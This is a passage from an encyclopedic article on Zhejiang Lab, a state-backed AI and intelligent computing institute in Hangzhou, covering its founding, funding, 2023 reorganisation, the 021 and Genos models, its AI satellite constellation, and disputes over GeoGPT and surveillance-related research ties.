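# Zhejiang Lab: state-backed AI and intelligent computing research in Hangzhou

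## Founding, funding and place in China's laboratory system

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室, sometimes rendered as Zhijiang Laboratory) is a state-backed research institute in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba founded it in 2017. It works on "intelligent computing", its term for both computing that uses artificial intelligence to run better and computing that supports artificial intelligence. It runs large computing clusters, trains AI models for scientists and has launched a group of linked satellites that carry AI models. The lab and Chinese state media present it as a strategic national asset that provides open tools to scientists worldwide, while its critics call it part of China's surveillance and security system.

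### The founding notice

Zhejiang province set up the lab in the hope of gaining a national laboratory. On 21 August 2017 the provincial government, 浙江省人民政府 (2017), announced the new institute in a notice to its cities, counties and departments. It said one reason was to speed up the creation of a "network information" national laboratory. National laboratories are the top tier of China's state laboratories, and only the central government can approve one. The province could, however, found its own institute, staff and equip it, and then seek Beijing's approval. At the end of the notice, the government said the lab should recruit and begin research quickly to lay a solid foundation for the national one.

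With that audience in mind, the province told the lab to work in areas where the state was planning national laboratories and major science projects, and to build on what Zhejiang already did well. The five resulting research directions, all based on big data and cloud computing, were future network computing, general-purpose AI, information security, sensing and interconnection, and smart manufacturing.

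The lab was to be a "mixed-ownership" research institution, with public and private funding. The province described the structure as one body, two cores and many points. The body was the lab itself, which the province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba would fund jointly. The university and Alibaba were the cores, and the points were other universities, institutes and companies, in China and abroad, that would contribute their strengths. A director would run the lab under a council.

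The lab opened on 6 September 2017 in Hangzhou's Artificial Intelligence Town, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017). *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab* (Dou, 2017) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Zhang Yong, traced the lab to a research programme the company began that March. The programme, codenamed NASA, covered machine learning, chips, the internet of things and biological recognition. The lab's director, Zhu Shiqiang, came from Zhejiang University, where he was a professor and deputy secretary of the Party committee. Lu Yongxiang, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, headed the advisory committee.

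### Provincial rank, national ambition

China's laboratory system has a small top tier of national laboratories. Weinstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *China's State Key Laboratory System*, counted 20, seven of them titled national research centres. Below them are hundreds of state key laboratories, most of them inside universities, companies and academy institutes, which pursue narrower lines of work such as pattern recognition or coal extraction. Of the more than 15 new national laboratories that the Ministry of Science and Technology approved in 2006, only one, a marine science laboratory in Qingdao, existed by 2021. In 2017, the year of Zhejiang's notice, the ministry announced that it would reform the whole system, which may be why the province acted then.

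The reform has since changed some of the labels. Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) now distinguishes between three national laboratories in the city, two Shanghai bases of national laboratories, a reorganised class of "national key laboratories", and the city's own key laboratories. An institution can therefore belong to the national system without being a national laboratory.

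Provincial laboratories are a separate and much larger category. 宋, 钟 and colleagues (2023), in *我国省实验室的建设体系分析与相关建议研究*, a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe them as platforms that provinces build to serve both national goals and their own, and report that more than 100 had already been built. The Zhejiang provincial government (浙江省人民政府, 2019) set a target of ten by 2022 in a policy on basic research.

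The first four labs followed in July 2020, all in Hangzhou. The province told Zhejiang Lab to found the Zhejiang Provincial Lab for Intelligent Science and Technology, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs*. In practice this was a new title for the same institute. 杭州科技 (2020), a journal that Hangzhou's science bureau oversees, profiled the two as a single body with the same staff and research.

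The journal's December 2020 issue also shows how loosely local officials used the title "national laboratory". Its map of the city's research resources places Zhejiang Lab and the life-science institute Westlake Laboratory in the "national laboratory building sequence". Two pages later, the same article calls them Hangzhou's two national laboratories. Yet it also urges the city to create a national laboratory and achieve a "breakthrough from zero", and it quotes a city plan to help the two institutes become national laboratories. These passages are consistent only if both were still candidates at the time.

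Official descriptions from 2026 still do not give the lab the title. *活力中国调研行丨探访之江实验室* (徐 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, called it an important engine of the province's AI development. *活力中国调研行丨浙江* (都, 夏 and colleagues, 2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described it as a non-profit "new-type" research institution that is building a "national strategic science and technology force", the state's term for institutions it relies on for research of national importance. The lab's Party secretary, Tong Guili, told the same newspaper that November that the lab would keep striving to build such a force in intelligent computing (江, 2026, *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”*). This wording suggests that the lab does not yet hold that rank. Its documented rank is that of a provincial laboratory. It may also have a lesser place in the national system, for instance as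 a base of the kind Shanghai has, but none of these accounts mentions one.

### Money, staff and Alibaba's part

The closest figure to an official budget comes from the province's announcement of its first four provincial laboratories, when total investment was planned to average 10 billion yuan per laboratory over five years, according to 杭州科技. That is between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion at 2020 exchange rates, similar to the provincial funding of at least $1.25 billion cited by the lab's critics. The planned average, however, includes money from all investors, and the four laboratories may not have received equal shares. Zhejiang Lab's share was probably one of the larger ones. At its opening in 2017, Zhu called it the biggest laboratory in the province and the one with the most investment, the financial news service Yicai Global later reported.

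For recent years, only an upper limit on Zhejiang Lab's provincial funding is public. The province's economic policy for 2025, reproduced by the trade site Laoyaoba, sets aside 5.522 billion yuan (roughly $770 million) for all major science and innovation platforms in Zhejiang, without a public figure for the lab's share. The policy also commits the province to assessing the platforms and dropping weak ones.

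In December 2018 the province began work on a science park around the lab, with a planned area of 90.53 hectares, according to China Daily's *Science park centering on Zhejiang Lab inaugurated in Hangzhou* (2019). The lab's staff grew to more than 1,800 by the end of 2020, including 11 members of Chinese or foreign academies. By July 2023 it had 2,200 staff, and over 90 per cent of its researchers had doctorates, Yicai Global reported. This is a very large staff for a Chinese laboratory. Among the government-run state key laboratories for which Weinstein and colleagues could find staff figures, the average had 66 full-time employees and the largest had 205.

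Alibaba's role is less clear than the founding formula suggests. In 2020 杭州科技 still listed the company with the province and the university as one of the lab's builders, and classed the lab as a public institution (the legal category for bodies such as state universities and hospitals) with mixed ownership. But under the same provincial notice, Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, led a separate laboratory, Lakeside Laboratory, which covers data science and overlaps considerably with Zhejiang Lab. By 2023 Yicai Global named the province as sponsor and Zhejiang University as co-organiser, but did not mention Alibaba as a backer. The three state-media reports from 2026 name several corporate partners, mostly in satellites and chips, but not Alibaba.

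None of this proves that Alibaba has pulled out, and no account gives the size of its stake or payments. It still has a visible personal link to the lab through Wang Jian, the founder of its cloud computing business, who has been the lab's director since July 2023.

### The "second start-up" of 2023

The provincial government announced Wang's appointment as director on 18 July 2023. Wang, then 60 and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had been executive vice president of Microsoft Research Asia before joining Alibaba, where he set up Alibaba Cloud in 2009 and managed the development of its operating system, Apsara. He appears to have succeeded Zhu directly, as there is no record of anyone holding the post between them. Zhu was director when the lab opened in 2017 and still held the post in September 2018, according to China Daily's *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost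 AI development* (2018). 陆's *之江实验室启动建设智能计算数字反应堆* reports that Zhu also spoke as director when the lab launched its "digital reactor", a platform that matches computing tasks to the best available machines and methods.

In the same month, the lab began a reorganisation that it calls its "second start-up" (二次创业). After a discussion with all staff, the leadership decided to focus solely on intelligent computing and its application to science. Explaining the choice to 都 and colleagues, Wang said that a national strategic force has to explore areas where there is no consensus yet, but should not try to do everything.

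Before 2023 the lab worked in a wide range of fields. On a single day in September 2018 it added five research centres, for robots, machine learning, chips, healthcare data and search in cyberspace. By 2020 the robotics centre alone had nearly 100 full-time researchers, working on deep-sea robots, two-legged robots and a low-altitude aircraft that could carry people. In September 2022 the lab presented more than ten results, its largest release to date, ranging from computing to core devices and equipment, the provincial newspaper 浙江日报 (2022) reported. That November the lab and the China Computer Federation invited proposals for a joint research fund under eight headings, including acoustics, two-legged robots, human-like senses and cryptography (CCF, 2022).

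Intelligent computing was already one of the lab's research areas in those years. The lab launched a batch of major projects under that name in October 2020, according to Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020), and the digital reactor that Zhu presented began with projects in materials, crop breeding, drugs, astronomy and genes. Wang therefore inherited both intelligent computing and AI for science. In 2023 the lab changed how much weight it gave to its other work.

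It also changed how the lab organises people. 江 gives the fullest account, from interviews with the lab's managers. The managers criticised the old lab's 32 research centres for "unit rigidity" (单元固化). Each centre kept its own projects, money and staff, nobody could move resources between centres, and the lab could not put together teams for major tasks. Li Chao, the technical chief of the satellite project, blamed the principal investigator system, in which a senior scientist runs a group and its budget.

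The lab replaced the 32 centres with eight and set up four "task headquarters" (总体部) alongside them, for computing clusters, data, scientific models and satellites. In the lab's military shorthand, the headquarters "fight" and the centres "build". Each headquarters is set up for one large project and draws its staff from several centres. It is run by a technical chief, who divides the work into parts and makes sure they fit together, and an administrative chief, who finds the resources and deals with other departments and outside partners. The research centres are permanent and keep improving the skills and tools that the projects use.

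The managers cite speed as evidence that the new system worked. The lab finished a large computing cluster in 203 days and launched its first 12 satellites 287 days after approving the project, and Li said the old system could not have managed the latter. He may be right, but there is no comparable project from before 2023 to measure these against, and 26 companies shared the work on the satellites. In 2020, 杭州科技 was already praising the lab for breaking down barriers between disciplines and assembling large teams on demand, with the robotics centre as an example. Six years later, the official account was that such teams had been impossible to form. If the 2020 account was too favourable to the lab, the later one may be too.

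The lab also had trouble staffing the new projects, because people who could train large AI models were scarce. Sun Yi, the head of human resources, said big technology companies were paying the best of them around 10 million yuan a year. The lab could not match that pay or the titles and prestige of the leading universities, so in March 2024 it began to train its own people in what it calls "seed classes". Applicants to the first class needed only basic programming skills and experience using a large model.

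A seed class is more like a project team than a course. Participants leave their usual jobs for 45 days to six months to train a particular model, with mentors, data and computing time from the lab, and the class ends when the task is done. At first only the lab's own staff could join. The lab later opened the classes to companies, universities, research institutes and ministries, and ran some of them jointly. One with China's national observatory produced an astronomy model, and one with the research institute of the genomics company BGI produced a model of the human genome. By November 2026 the lab had held 35 classes, averaging about 46 people each, and had trained more than 1,600 people from the lab and over 30 partner organisations. Because the total includes partners' staff, it is a poor measure of how many new specialists the lab itself gained. For its own younger staff, the lab has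 also created a promotion route for "outstanding contributions" and opened technical lead posts to competition, and 95 of them advanced in these ways in about two years.

It is unclear what happened to the people who did not fit the new plan. The lab made its managers reapply for their posts, regrouped its staff and cut its centres from 32 to eight, so many heads of centre must have lost their positions. 江 gives no figures for departures or dismissals. The account relies on what the lab's leaders and partners chose to tell a state newspaper, and no independent report has been found to check it against. The headcount of 2,200 dates from the month the reorganisation began, so it does not show how many people left.

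## The computing clusters, scientific models and satellites it has built

Since 2023 the lab has based its work on the argument that research in every field will speed up if scientists everywhere can share computing power, data and models. Wang described the kind of model he has in mind in a Beijing speech, reported by 赵 (2026) in *科学基础模型不是大语言模型的一个“垂直应用”*. He argued that an AI system that reads scientific papers learns only what people have written about nature. Over 70 per cent of the key information in the earth sciences lies in raw observations such as seismic waves, magnetic fields and spectra, and DNA and protein structures are not ordinary text either. A model trained directly on such data might find links that no specialist would look for, because the borders between disciplines come from the limits of human knowledge.

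Few research groups could process the data from China's FAST radio telescope on their own. The telescope produces about 3 petabytes a month (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to slides by a member of the lab's astronomy team, 张 (2022), *天文大数据智能计算与服务平台*. Keeping only a tenth of that takes about 4 petabytes of storage a year, and 张 estimates that processing data on this scale takes hundreds of PFLOPS of computing power (one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second).

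By sharing computing resources with partners, the lab gave Deng Kaiwen, a young biologist, the chance to work on a large model of the genome. He told 人民日报 (*架AI之桥 解生命密码*, 2026) that he had wanted to train one as a student but lacked the computing resources. In July 2025 he joined the research institute of BGI, one of the lab's partners, and within a week he was in Hangzhou working on such a model with the lab. His story does not show how good the resulting tools are, and the lab has published far more about some of them than others.

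### The digital reactor and the clusters

The lab's best-known computing result from its early years ran on another institution's machine, so it is not evidence of the quality of the lab's own clusters. In 2021 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, to a 14-member team from Zhejiang Lab, Tsinghua University, the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi and a quantum research centre in Shanghai. The team simulated a random quantum circuit on a new Sunway supercomputer. The simulation took 304 seconds to complete a sampling task that Google had estimated would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years.

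Its own programme began in October 2021 with the "digital reactor". Chips of different designs use different instructions, so scientists often have to rewrite their software for each machine, while other machines stand idle. The reactor was meant to address this, and its core is an operating system called Zhijiang Yaoguang. 浙江日报 reported that a "resource connector" first joins supercomputers and AI clusters into one pool. The system then sends data and tasks to the machines that suit them. A library of ready-made algorithms spares users from writing their own, and some scientists could run a standard analysis without any programming.

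Version 1.0 was still in testing in September 2022. The lab aimed to bring together up to 10,000 PFLOPS and to lose less than 10 per cent of the machines' combined power in joining them. 浙江日报 gave no measurements for either figure. Besides science, the planned uses in 张's slides include industry, finance, government services and information security.

The newspaper credited the reactor with an important part in the lab's discovery of the first persistently active source of fast radio bursts, which are very short flashes of radio waves from distant space. The lab's astronomers published the discovery in *Nature* in June 2022. The source is almost certainly the one 张 lists as FRB 190520. The number is the date of the observation, 20 May 2019, more than two years before the lab began building the operating system. The reactor may have helped with later analysis, but it did not yet exist when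 the telescope picked up the signal. The evidence that the reactor has been used is firmer in crop breeding, where two outside institutes were already working with its platform.

By April 2023 the lab reportedly had 608 A100 chips, made by the US company Nvidia and widely used for training AI, with a stated total of 370 PFLOPS. It also had Chinese chips rated at 135 PFLOPS. The Nvidia total depends on which of the A100's peak speeds is used. Nvidia lists 312 trillion operations per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training AI models, and 624 trillion with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the corresponding numbers in the model are zero.

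- Without sparsity: 608 × 312 trillion = about 190 PFLOPS
- With sparsity: 608 × 624 trillion = about 379 PFLOPS

Only the second figure is close to the stated 370, though the A100 also reaches 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers, which would give the same total. Most training cannot use the shortcut, so for that work the chips could reach only about half the advertised speed. Even at the advertised speeds, the whole inventory came to 505 PFLOPS, about a twentieth of the total planned for the reactor, and other institutions' machines would have had to supply the rest.

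The cluster that the lab later built in 203 days has about 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, or roughly 16 times the number of A100s. 江 does not name the chips' maker or give their speed. Chinese suppliers are plausible because the US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the lab already works with one, MetaX, on its satellites. The lab trained its genome model with Megatron-LM, a program that Nvidia wrote, but this is weak evidence of Nvidia hardware because Chinese chipmakers have adapted the program to their own chips. It remains unclear who made the cluster's chips and, more importantly, how much of its time goes to scientists outside the lab.

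The lab's data service, called Haina, connects more than 60 petabytes of open data and over 2,000 scientific datasets, according to 江. These figures also come only from the lab.

### The 021 model and OneAstronomy

The lab's largest model is 021, named for "zero to one". It has 236 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and 江 reports that the lab trained it from scratch. Wang wanted to make scientific data "first-class citizens", with text, computer code and measurements represented together in one model. A language model's basic unit, or token, is usually a piece of a word, but a model of this kind also needs tokens for a stretch of spectrum or a seismic wave. Wang said preparing the data was the hard part.

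It is impossible to judge how far 021 has achieved this because the lab does not appear to have published a technical report, test scores or the model's weights, the learned parameters that others would need to run it. It is therefore also unclear what data the lab used to train 021, how it turned them into tokens or how much computing the training took. Even the short descriptions of the model differ. 江's account gives understanding across types of data as one of its three foundations, while 赵's version of the speech gives understanding across languages, a much more ordinary ability.

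In one of two examples Wang offered, Sebastian Pios, a researcher at the lab, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of several molecules, and one result contradicted a long-accepted entry in a 75-year-old reference database. Pios assumed the model was wrong, but the original literature showed that the error was in the database. *Nature* reported the episode in August 2026. Wang did not say that the model was 021.

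In the other example, a team designing solid electrolytes for batteries did use 021, and the model's suggestions drew on physics, chemistry, biology and even astronomy. Wang said this made generating designs more efficient, but gave no figure, and described the work as closer to free exploration than to research in the full sense.

OneAstronomy, which the lab developed with China's national observatory, has a narrower purpose and a clearer rationale. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Zhejiang Lab (2026) explained why astronomy suits such a model. Telescopes produce huge amounts of noisy data in which discoveries are rare, and astronomers cannot experiment on stars, so they have to draw statistical conclusions from observations. The same object may also appear in an image, a spectrum and a light curve (a record of its changing brightness). A model trained on all three could connect them, much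 as Edwin Hubble did in his head a century ago. The slides contain no test results, and there appears to be no paper showing whether OneAstronomy beats existing methods.

### Genos, the model with a published record

Genos, a model of the human genome, is the best test of the lab's case because its developers have published the weights and a paper, *Genos* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), describing how they built it. The lab and BGI's research institute released the model in October 2025 after several months' work by a team that grew to about 130 people.

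DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, written as A, T, C and G. Genos learns to predict the next base in a stretch of DNA, as a language model learns to predict the next word. It can take in up to a million bases at once, which matters because two distant stretches of DNA may together control a single gene. The larger version uses a "mixture of experts" design to save computing. Each layer contains eight specialised sub-networks but uses only two for each base, so about 2.9 billion of the model's 10.3 billion parameters are active at a time. A smaller version has 1.2 billion parameters.

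The team argued that earlier models had been trained on too little human genetic variety. It trained Genos on 636 human genomes from international collections, first in pieces of about 8,000 bases and then in pieces of up to a million. The 636 appear to consist of two genomes from each of 317 people, one inherited from each parent, plus two standard reference genomes. That is fewer people than the total suggests, but still far more variety than a single reference genome offers.

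Training used 256 graphics chips, fewer than half the number of A100s that the lab reportedly had in 2023. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), the larger version needed about 4 × 10²² operations. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 256 A100s would need almost three weeks, and longer with the extra work that long sequences require. This supports the lab's argument about access, because the job was too big for a student to run but small for a shared cluster.

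Lin and colleagues tested both versions on 13 tasks against five other models. The strongest of these was Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on the DNA of many species. The scores below measure how well a model separates two or more classes, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Better Genos version | Best rival |
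|---|---|---|
| Harmful variants | 0.933 | 0.917 (Evo 2, 40B) |
| Enhancers, short sequences | 0.872 | 0.818 (GENERator) |
| Mutation hotspots, 32,768 bases | 0.963 | 0.961 (Evo 2, 40B) |
| Enhancers, 8,000 bases | 0.7532 | 0.7527 (Evo 2, 40B) |
| Variants that alter gene activity | 0.699 | 0.705 (Evo 2, 40B) |
| H3K36me3, a chemical mark on DNA's packaging | 0.766 | 0.882 (Evo 2, 40B) |
| Splice sites | 0.799 | 0.914 (Evo 2, 40B) |

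Genos came first in eight of the 13 tasks. That is a strong result for a model a quarter of the size of its main competitor, but it contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that Genos "uniformly surpasses" the best existing models. Some of the wins were tiny. Three of the wins came from mutation-hotspot tests that the team designed itself, and the team did not run Evo 2 on the longest of these. The losses were larger, especially on splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins the copy of a gene.

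Lin and colleagues also adapted the smaller version to predict gene activity in two types of cell. Its predictions for the whole genome correlated with laboratory measurements at 0.86 to 0.93. But the training samples covered all of chromosomes 1 to 22, so the test seems to have measured mainly how well the model reproduced data it had already seen. The paper's claim that the larger version outperforms AlphaGenome, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, rests on preliminary work with one chromosome.

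The medical claims go further than this evidence. eHangzhou's *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'* (2026) reports the lab's claim that Genos had come close to expert accuracy in tasks including rare disease diagnosis. In the paper's case study, the team combined Genos with a language model and used questions built from known disease mutations and a database of biological pathways. Answering these questions is much easier than diagnosing a patient whose mutation nobody has identified. 人民日报 reports that nearly 40 hospitals, universities and other bodies are now working with the team. Results from the hospitals would be a better test of the medical claims.

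The team has continued to publish improvements to the model. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a table of DNA patterns, one to six bases long, that the model can look up instead of working out each time. This raised scores by up to 14 per cent on some tasks. The table worked best when the model looked back over 21 bases, which is almost exactly two turns of the DNA helix. The earlier version was trained only on human DNA, but the team trained this one on equal amounts of human and non-human DNA, with the non-human half mostly from other primates.

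Anyone can download Genos and the later module. Some time after mid-December 2025, the Hugging Face page of BGI-HangzhouAI, which publishes Genos, showed 60 recent downloads of the original 10-billion-parameter model and 19 of the smaller one. The true numbers are probably higher, since Chinese users may well get it from domestic sites, but there was little sign of wide international use.

### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

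The lab's most unusual project puts AI models on satellites. Observation satellites collect far more data than they can send to Earth, because ground stations are few and radio links are slow. *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026) reports that less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground. Li Chao, the project's technical chief, gave the example of clouds, which operators used to discover only after receiving a spoiled picture. A satellite with its own AI model can detect a cloud at once, stop, and plan another attempt.

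The lab announced the constellation in November 2024, and a Long March 2D rocket carried the first 12 satellites into orbit on 14 May 2025. Each satellite has a computer and is connected to the others by laser links, which press reports at the launch said run at up to 100 gigabits per second. One satellite can take a picture and send it to another to analyse, and data can pass around the orbit until a satellite is in reach of a ground station. 江 calls it China's first space computing constellation with a fully linked orbit, while *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (2026), an article reposted on the portal Sina, claims a world first.

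The most powerful of the first 12 satellites can perform 744 trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to operations on 8-bit whole numbers, as it usually does, that is slightly more than a single A100 chip. Even if all 17 satellites now in orbit matched it, together they would equal about 20 of these chips, a tiny fraction of what the lab has on the ground. Jiang's statement that no other space computing constellation has more computing power may be true, but that doesn't require much computing power. The satellites' advantage is that their computers are next to the cameras.

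State media have reported three main tests:

- On 12 November 2025 a satellite taking routine pictures detected a fire in north-western China. Its model marked the flames and smoke and classed the fire as probable straw burning.
- On 6 February 2026 three satellites worked together to map water. 蒋, 宁 and colleagues (2026), in *三体计算星座*, describe the steps: the satellites took the images, processed them, passed data between themselves, ran a model and sent down the result. The model found the main bodies of water even though their surface was frozen.
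- Two satellites with X-ray detectors identified gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions in distant space. 戴 reports that this cut the data sent to Earth from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes and the processing time from hours to seconds, with 99 per cent accuracy.

The February test mattered most because it showed that the satellites could work as a network. The constellation had been in orbit for nine months without fully demonstrating this, its main feature. All three results come from the lab through state media, without a published paper or an outside check. The reports describe one fire and give no count of missed fires or false alarms, and the 99 per cent figure means little without the number of events the model judged.

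Processing data in orbit can also limit later research. In the speech where he called for raw data to come first, Wang praised Johannes Kepler for discovering the shape of planetary orbits from another astronomer's old records. A satellite that sends down only its conclusions leaves no such records unless it stores the original data and transmits it later. The reports do not describe what happens to the original data.

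Two more satellites followed on 24 July 2026. One carries MetaX chips and an AI model that monitors the satellite's health and plans its tasks, alone or with other satellites. The other runs weather models from Fudan University, a Shanghai institute and a Hangzhou company, intended to produce some forecasts in minutes instead of hours. By November the constellation had 17 satellites and had tested 28 AI models, up from 20 in July. The lab wants 1,000 satellites by about 2032, so that one passes over every place on Earth every three minutes. That would take more than 160 new satellites a year, almost ten times as many as it has launched so far.

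### The dual-use question

The objection to such satellites is that they would be just as useful to an army or a police force. A system that can detect something unusual on the ground, automatically check it again, direct another satellite to it and report within minutes can track ships or vehicles as well as fires. With 1,000 satellites, it could do so almost continuously. The lab's partners also have some interest in security. *三体计算星座再添两颗星* (林, 2026) lists "security situational awareness" (安全态势感知) first among the uses of the weather models, ahead of emergency management, shipping and aviation. The phrase is common in military and police work, but here it could just mean public safety.

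The lab responds that the constellation is a public good. Wang told 都 and colleagues that AI in the sky is meant to serve people on the ground, and the lab has started an "Olive Leaf" programme to open the satellites to researchers, companies and developers around the world. The uses it has described in any detail are civilian, and none of these reports mentions a military customer.

This reply does not settle the matter. Wang also says there is no need to decide yet what the constellation is for, since nobody foresaw washing machines when electricity was new. That is a reasonable view of infrastructure, but it leaves military uses open. The lab also stresses that it neither builds nor owns the satellites, so its intentions may not bind the companies that do. The risk would be easier to judge with published rules on who may direct the satellites and figures for the smallest object their cameras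 can make out. The tests so far, on fires, lakes and distant explosions, do not show whether the satellites could pick out a vehicle.

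## Foreign partnerships and the dispute over surveillance

GeoGPT, an AI system for earth scientists, is the lab's main example of the open tools it offers to foreign scientists. Critics argue that foreigners who work with the lab strengthen China's security system even when the project itself is harmless. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report on research with Western universities, makes this argument most fully.

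### GeoGPT and the offer of open tools

GeoGPT answers questions about geology, extracts information from scientific papers, writes computer code and draws charts. It grew out of Deep-time Digital Earth (DDE), a programme begun in 2019 under the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) to pool the world's geological data. Chinese funders provide most of DDE's money. The union put in about $20,000 a year, according to its *Decision on the concerns raised about the DDE program* (2025).

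*GeoGPT, the large earth science language model system* (Wang, 2024) explains that the lab's developers built GeoGPT on leading open-source language models, adding abilities that geologists need. They first used Qwen, made by Alibaba, one of the lab's founders. They later added Llama, from the US company Meta, and a model from the French company Mistral, and users can choose between them.

The lab released GeoGPT to the public on 28 April 2025 at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting in Vienna, according to Deep-time Digital Earth's *DDE Response to IUGS Communique* (2025). By November 2026 it had served 60,000 earth scientists in 145 countries, 江 reports, up from the 56,000 that Xinhua reported in July. Both figures come from the lab and seem to count everyone who has ever used the system, so the number of regular users may be much lower. In July 2026 UNESCO selected GeoGPT, the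 lab's Olive Leaf satellite programme and a set of research challenges in AI and science for its "Science Decade" programme.

The lab argues that such tools widen access and bring different specialists together. Shi Junhui, a deputy director of one of its research centres, told Xinhua that GeoGPT's developers include both the people who best understand the scientific problems and those who best understand the computing. Two European geophysicists, Hans Thybo and Irina Artemieva, said that the lab's willingness to give away its models and tools had persuaded them to join. Thybo chaired DDE's science committee and in 2024 signed its public defence of GeoGPT, so he is not an outside observer.

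### The geologists' complaints

That defence was a response to criticism from Paul Cleverley, a geologist and computer scientist at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, who had tested an early version. In *Geoscience AI in crisis?* (2024), he reported that the system censored some of his geological questions, sometimes without making this clear. It gave no sources for its answers, and he could not tell whether its developers had trained it on copyrighted papers. He also cited a 2020 article in which the Chinese scientist Chen Jun described DDE as critical to China's ability to find and secure resources around the world.

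Thybo and three other DDE leaders replied that none of them had noticed censorship, which they thought unlikely in a system built on geological information. They added that Cleverley had accessed the system many months earlier and that the team had since largely solved the problems. They dismissed the 2020 article as one author's opinion in a provincial magazine. Neither side listed the questions it had put to the system, so readers could not repeat the tests.

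Publishers had a more concrete worry, because another geological model, GeoGalactica, had used copyrighted papers, and its makers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had named DDE as a partner. They later said that naming DDE was a mistake. Cleverley was not convinced, because a 2024 paper whose authors included several senior DDE members had called the model a joint product. GeoGPT's managers say that GeoGalactica is not part of their system. The alarm still spread to GeoGPT, and *China's GeoGPT led to firing of top European geoscientist* (Voosen, 2024), an article in *Science*, reported panic among publishers over AI and foreign influence.

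The developers then made substantial changes, which Ludden and colleagues (2025) describe in *GeoGPT: An Update*. The new version's servers for international users are in Singapore. It uses "retrieval-augmented generation", in which the software searches a collection of papers and passes the relevant extracts to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Readers can trace the answer to particular articles, which directly addresses Cleverley's complaint about sources. Users can also choose an American or French base model and so avoid any filter that Alibaba had built into Qwen.

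Other complaints remained after the changes. Cleverley, in *GeoGPT: Concerns remain* (2025), found that the terms of use still barred questions that might "tarnish the image" of the Chinese state. This rule binds users whichever base model is running. GeoGPT's governance committee replied in *Clarifications around GeoGPT use, independence and governance* (2025), published in the magazine Geoscientist, that the terms had to comply with the law in many countries, including China, but did not say it would remove the clause.

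The two sides also use the word "open" differently. Anyone can download GeoGPT's weights, but the lab planned to publish only a list of the journals and publishers it had drawn on, and to withhold the training text, the databases behind the search function and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs used in training. Cleverley argued that other scientists therefore cannot reproduce the model or check it for bias. The committee said that some of the code belongs to other companies and cannot be released yet, but that it wants geologists to be able to build their own versions. Many AI companies call a model open on the same terms, but Cleverley is right that this falls short of the ordinary scientific standard that others should be able to repeat the work.

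Another disagreement concerns what happens to documents that users upload. Cleverley read the terms as giving the operator rights over these documents, and questioned whether it was ethical to offer free AI to geologists in poorer countries on that basis. The committee called this incorrect and said the hosted service neither stores uploads nor uses them without consent. No outside audit of the service appears to exist.

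Much of the distrust came from confusion about who was in charge. In 2024 the leaders of Deep-time Digital Earth (DDE) described GeoGPT as their own project. A year later the governance committee said that an engineering academy in Hangzhou had initiated it in 2022 at DDE's request, that Zhejiang Lab had developed it, and that it was now independent of both DDE and the union. DDE's *DDE 2025-2028* says instead that DDE and the lab began it together in 2024. The Science Council of Japan told Japanese geologists in 2025 that the relationship was unclear. It called GeoGPT a commercial program and listed member countries' fears about copyright and political use of the results.

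In March 2025, after some countries had indicated that they might leave the union, its executive committee voted unanimously to suspend all formal links with DDE for a year. The matters it told DDE to resolve included transparency about GeoGPT. The union did not accuse anyone of censorship or spying, and it said the decision did not reflect on the integrity of the people involved. DDE was due to report back in January 2026. It is unclear whether the union then restored the links, but DDE continued to operate, and in May 2026 it was presenting a new research initiative with money from China's science ministry.

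GeoGPT's new governance solved only part of the problem. The committee's two chairs, John Ludden and Richard Chuchla, are both based outside China. Ludden, a former president of the union, had led its review of DDE before joining the committee, and he gave up his seat on the union's executive to avoid a conflict of interest. But the committee, which is separate from DDE and the union, reports to a company executive committee of Wang and other managers and answers to the head of the lab.

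### *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*

The second dispute involves a much more serious accusation, about research papers. Strategy Risks, a US firm that investigates business risks connected with China, published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* on 8 December 2025 with the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group that also funded it. The report covers Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers reviewed tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). They looked for foreign co-authors, Western funders thanked in the papers, and ties between the two institutes and Chinese security bodies.

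NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports a count of 11,000 papers, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. Both totals combine Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai institute. The published accounts give no separate figure for Zhejiang Lab, but funding acknowledgements offer one clue. The Spectator Australia says the papers acknowledge the US National Science Foundation 106 times, while Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) attributes 13 such acknowledgements to the Shanghai institute. If both counts were made in the same way, about 93 belong to Zhejiang Lab.

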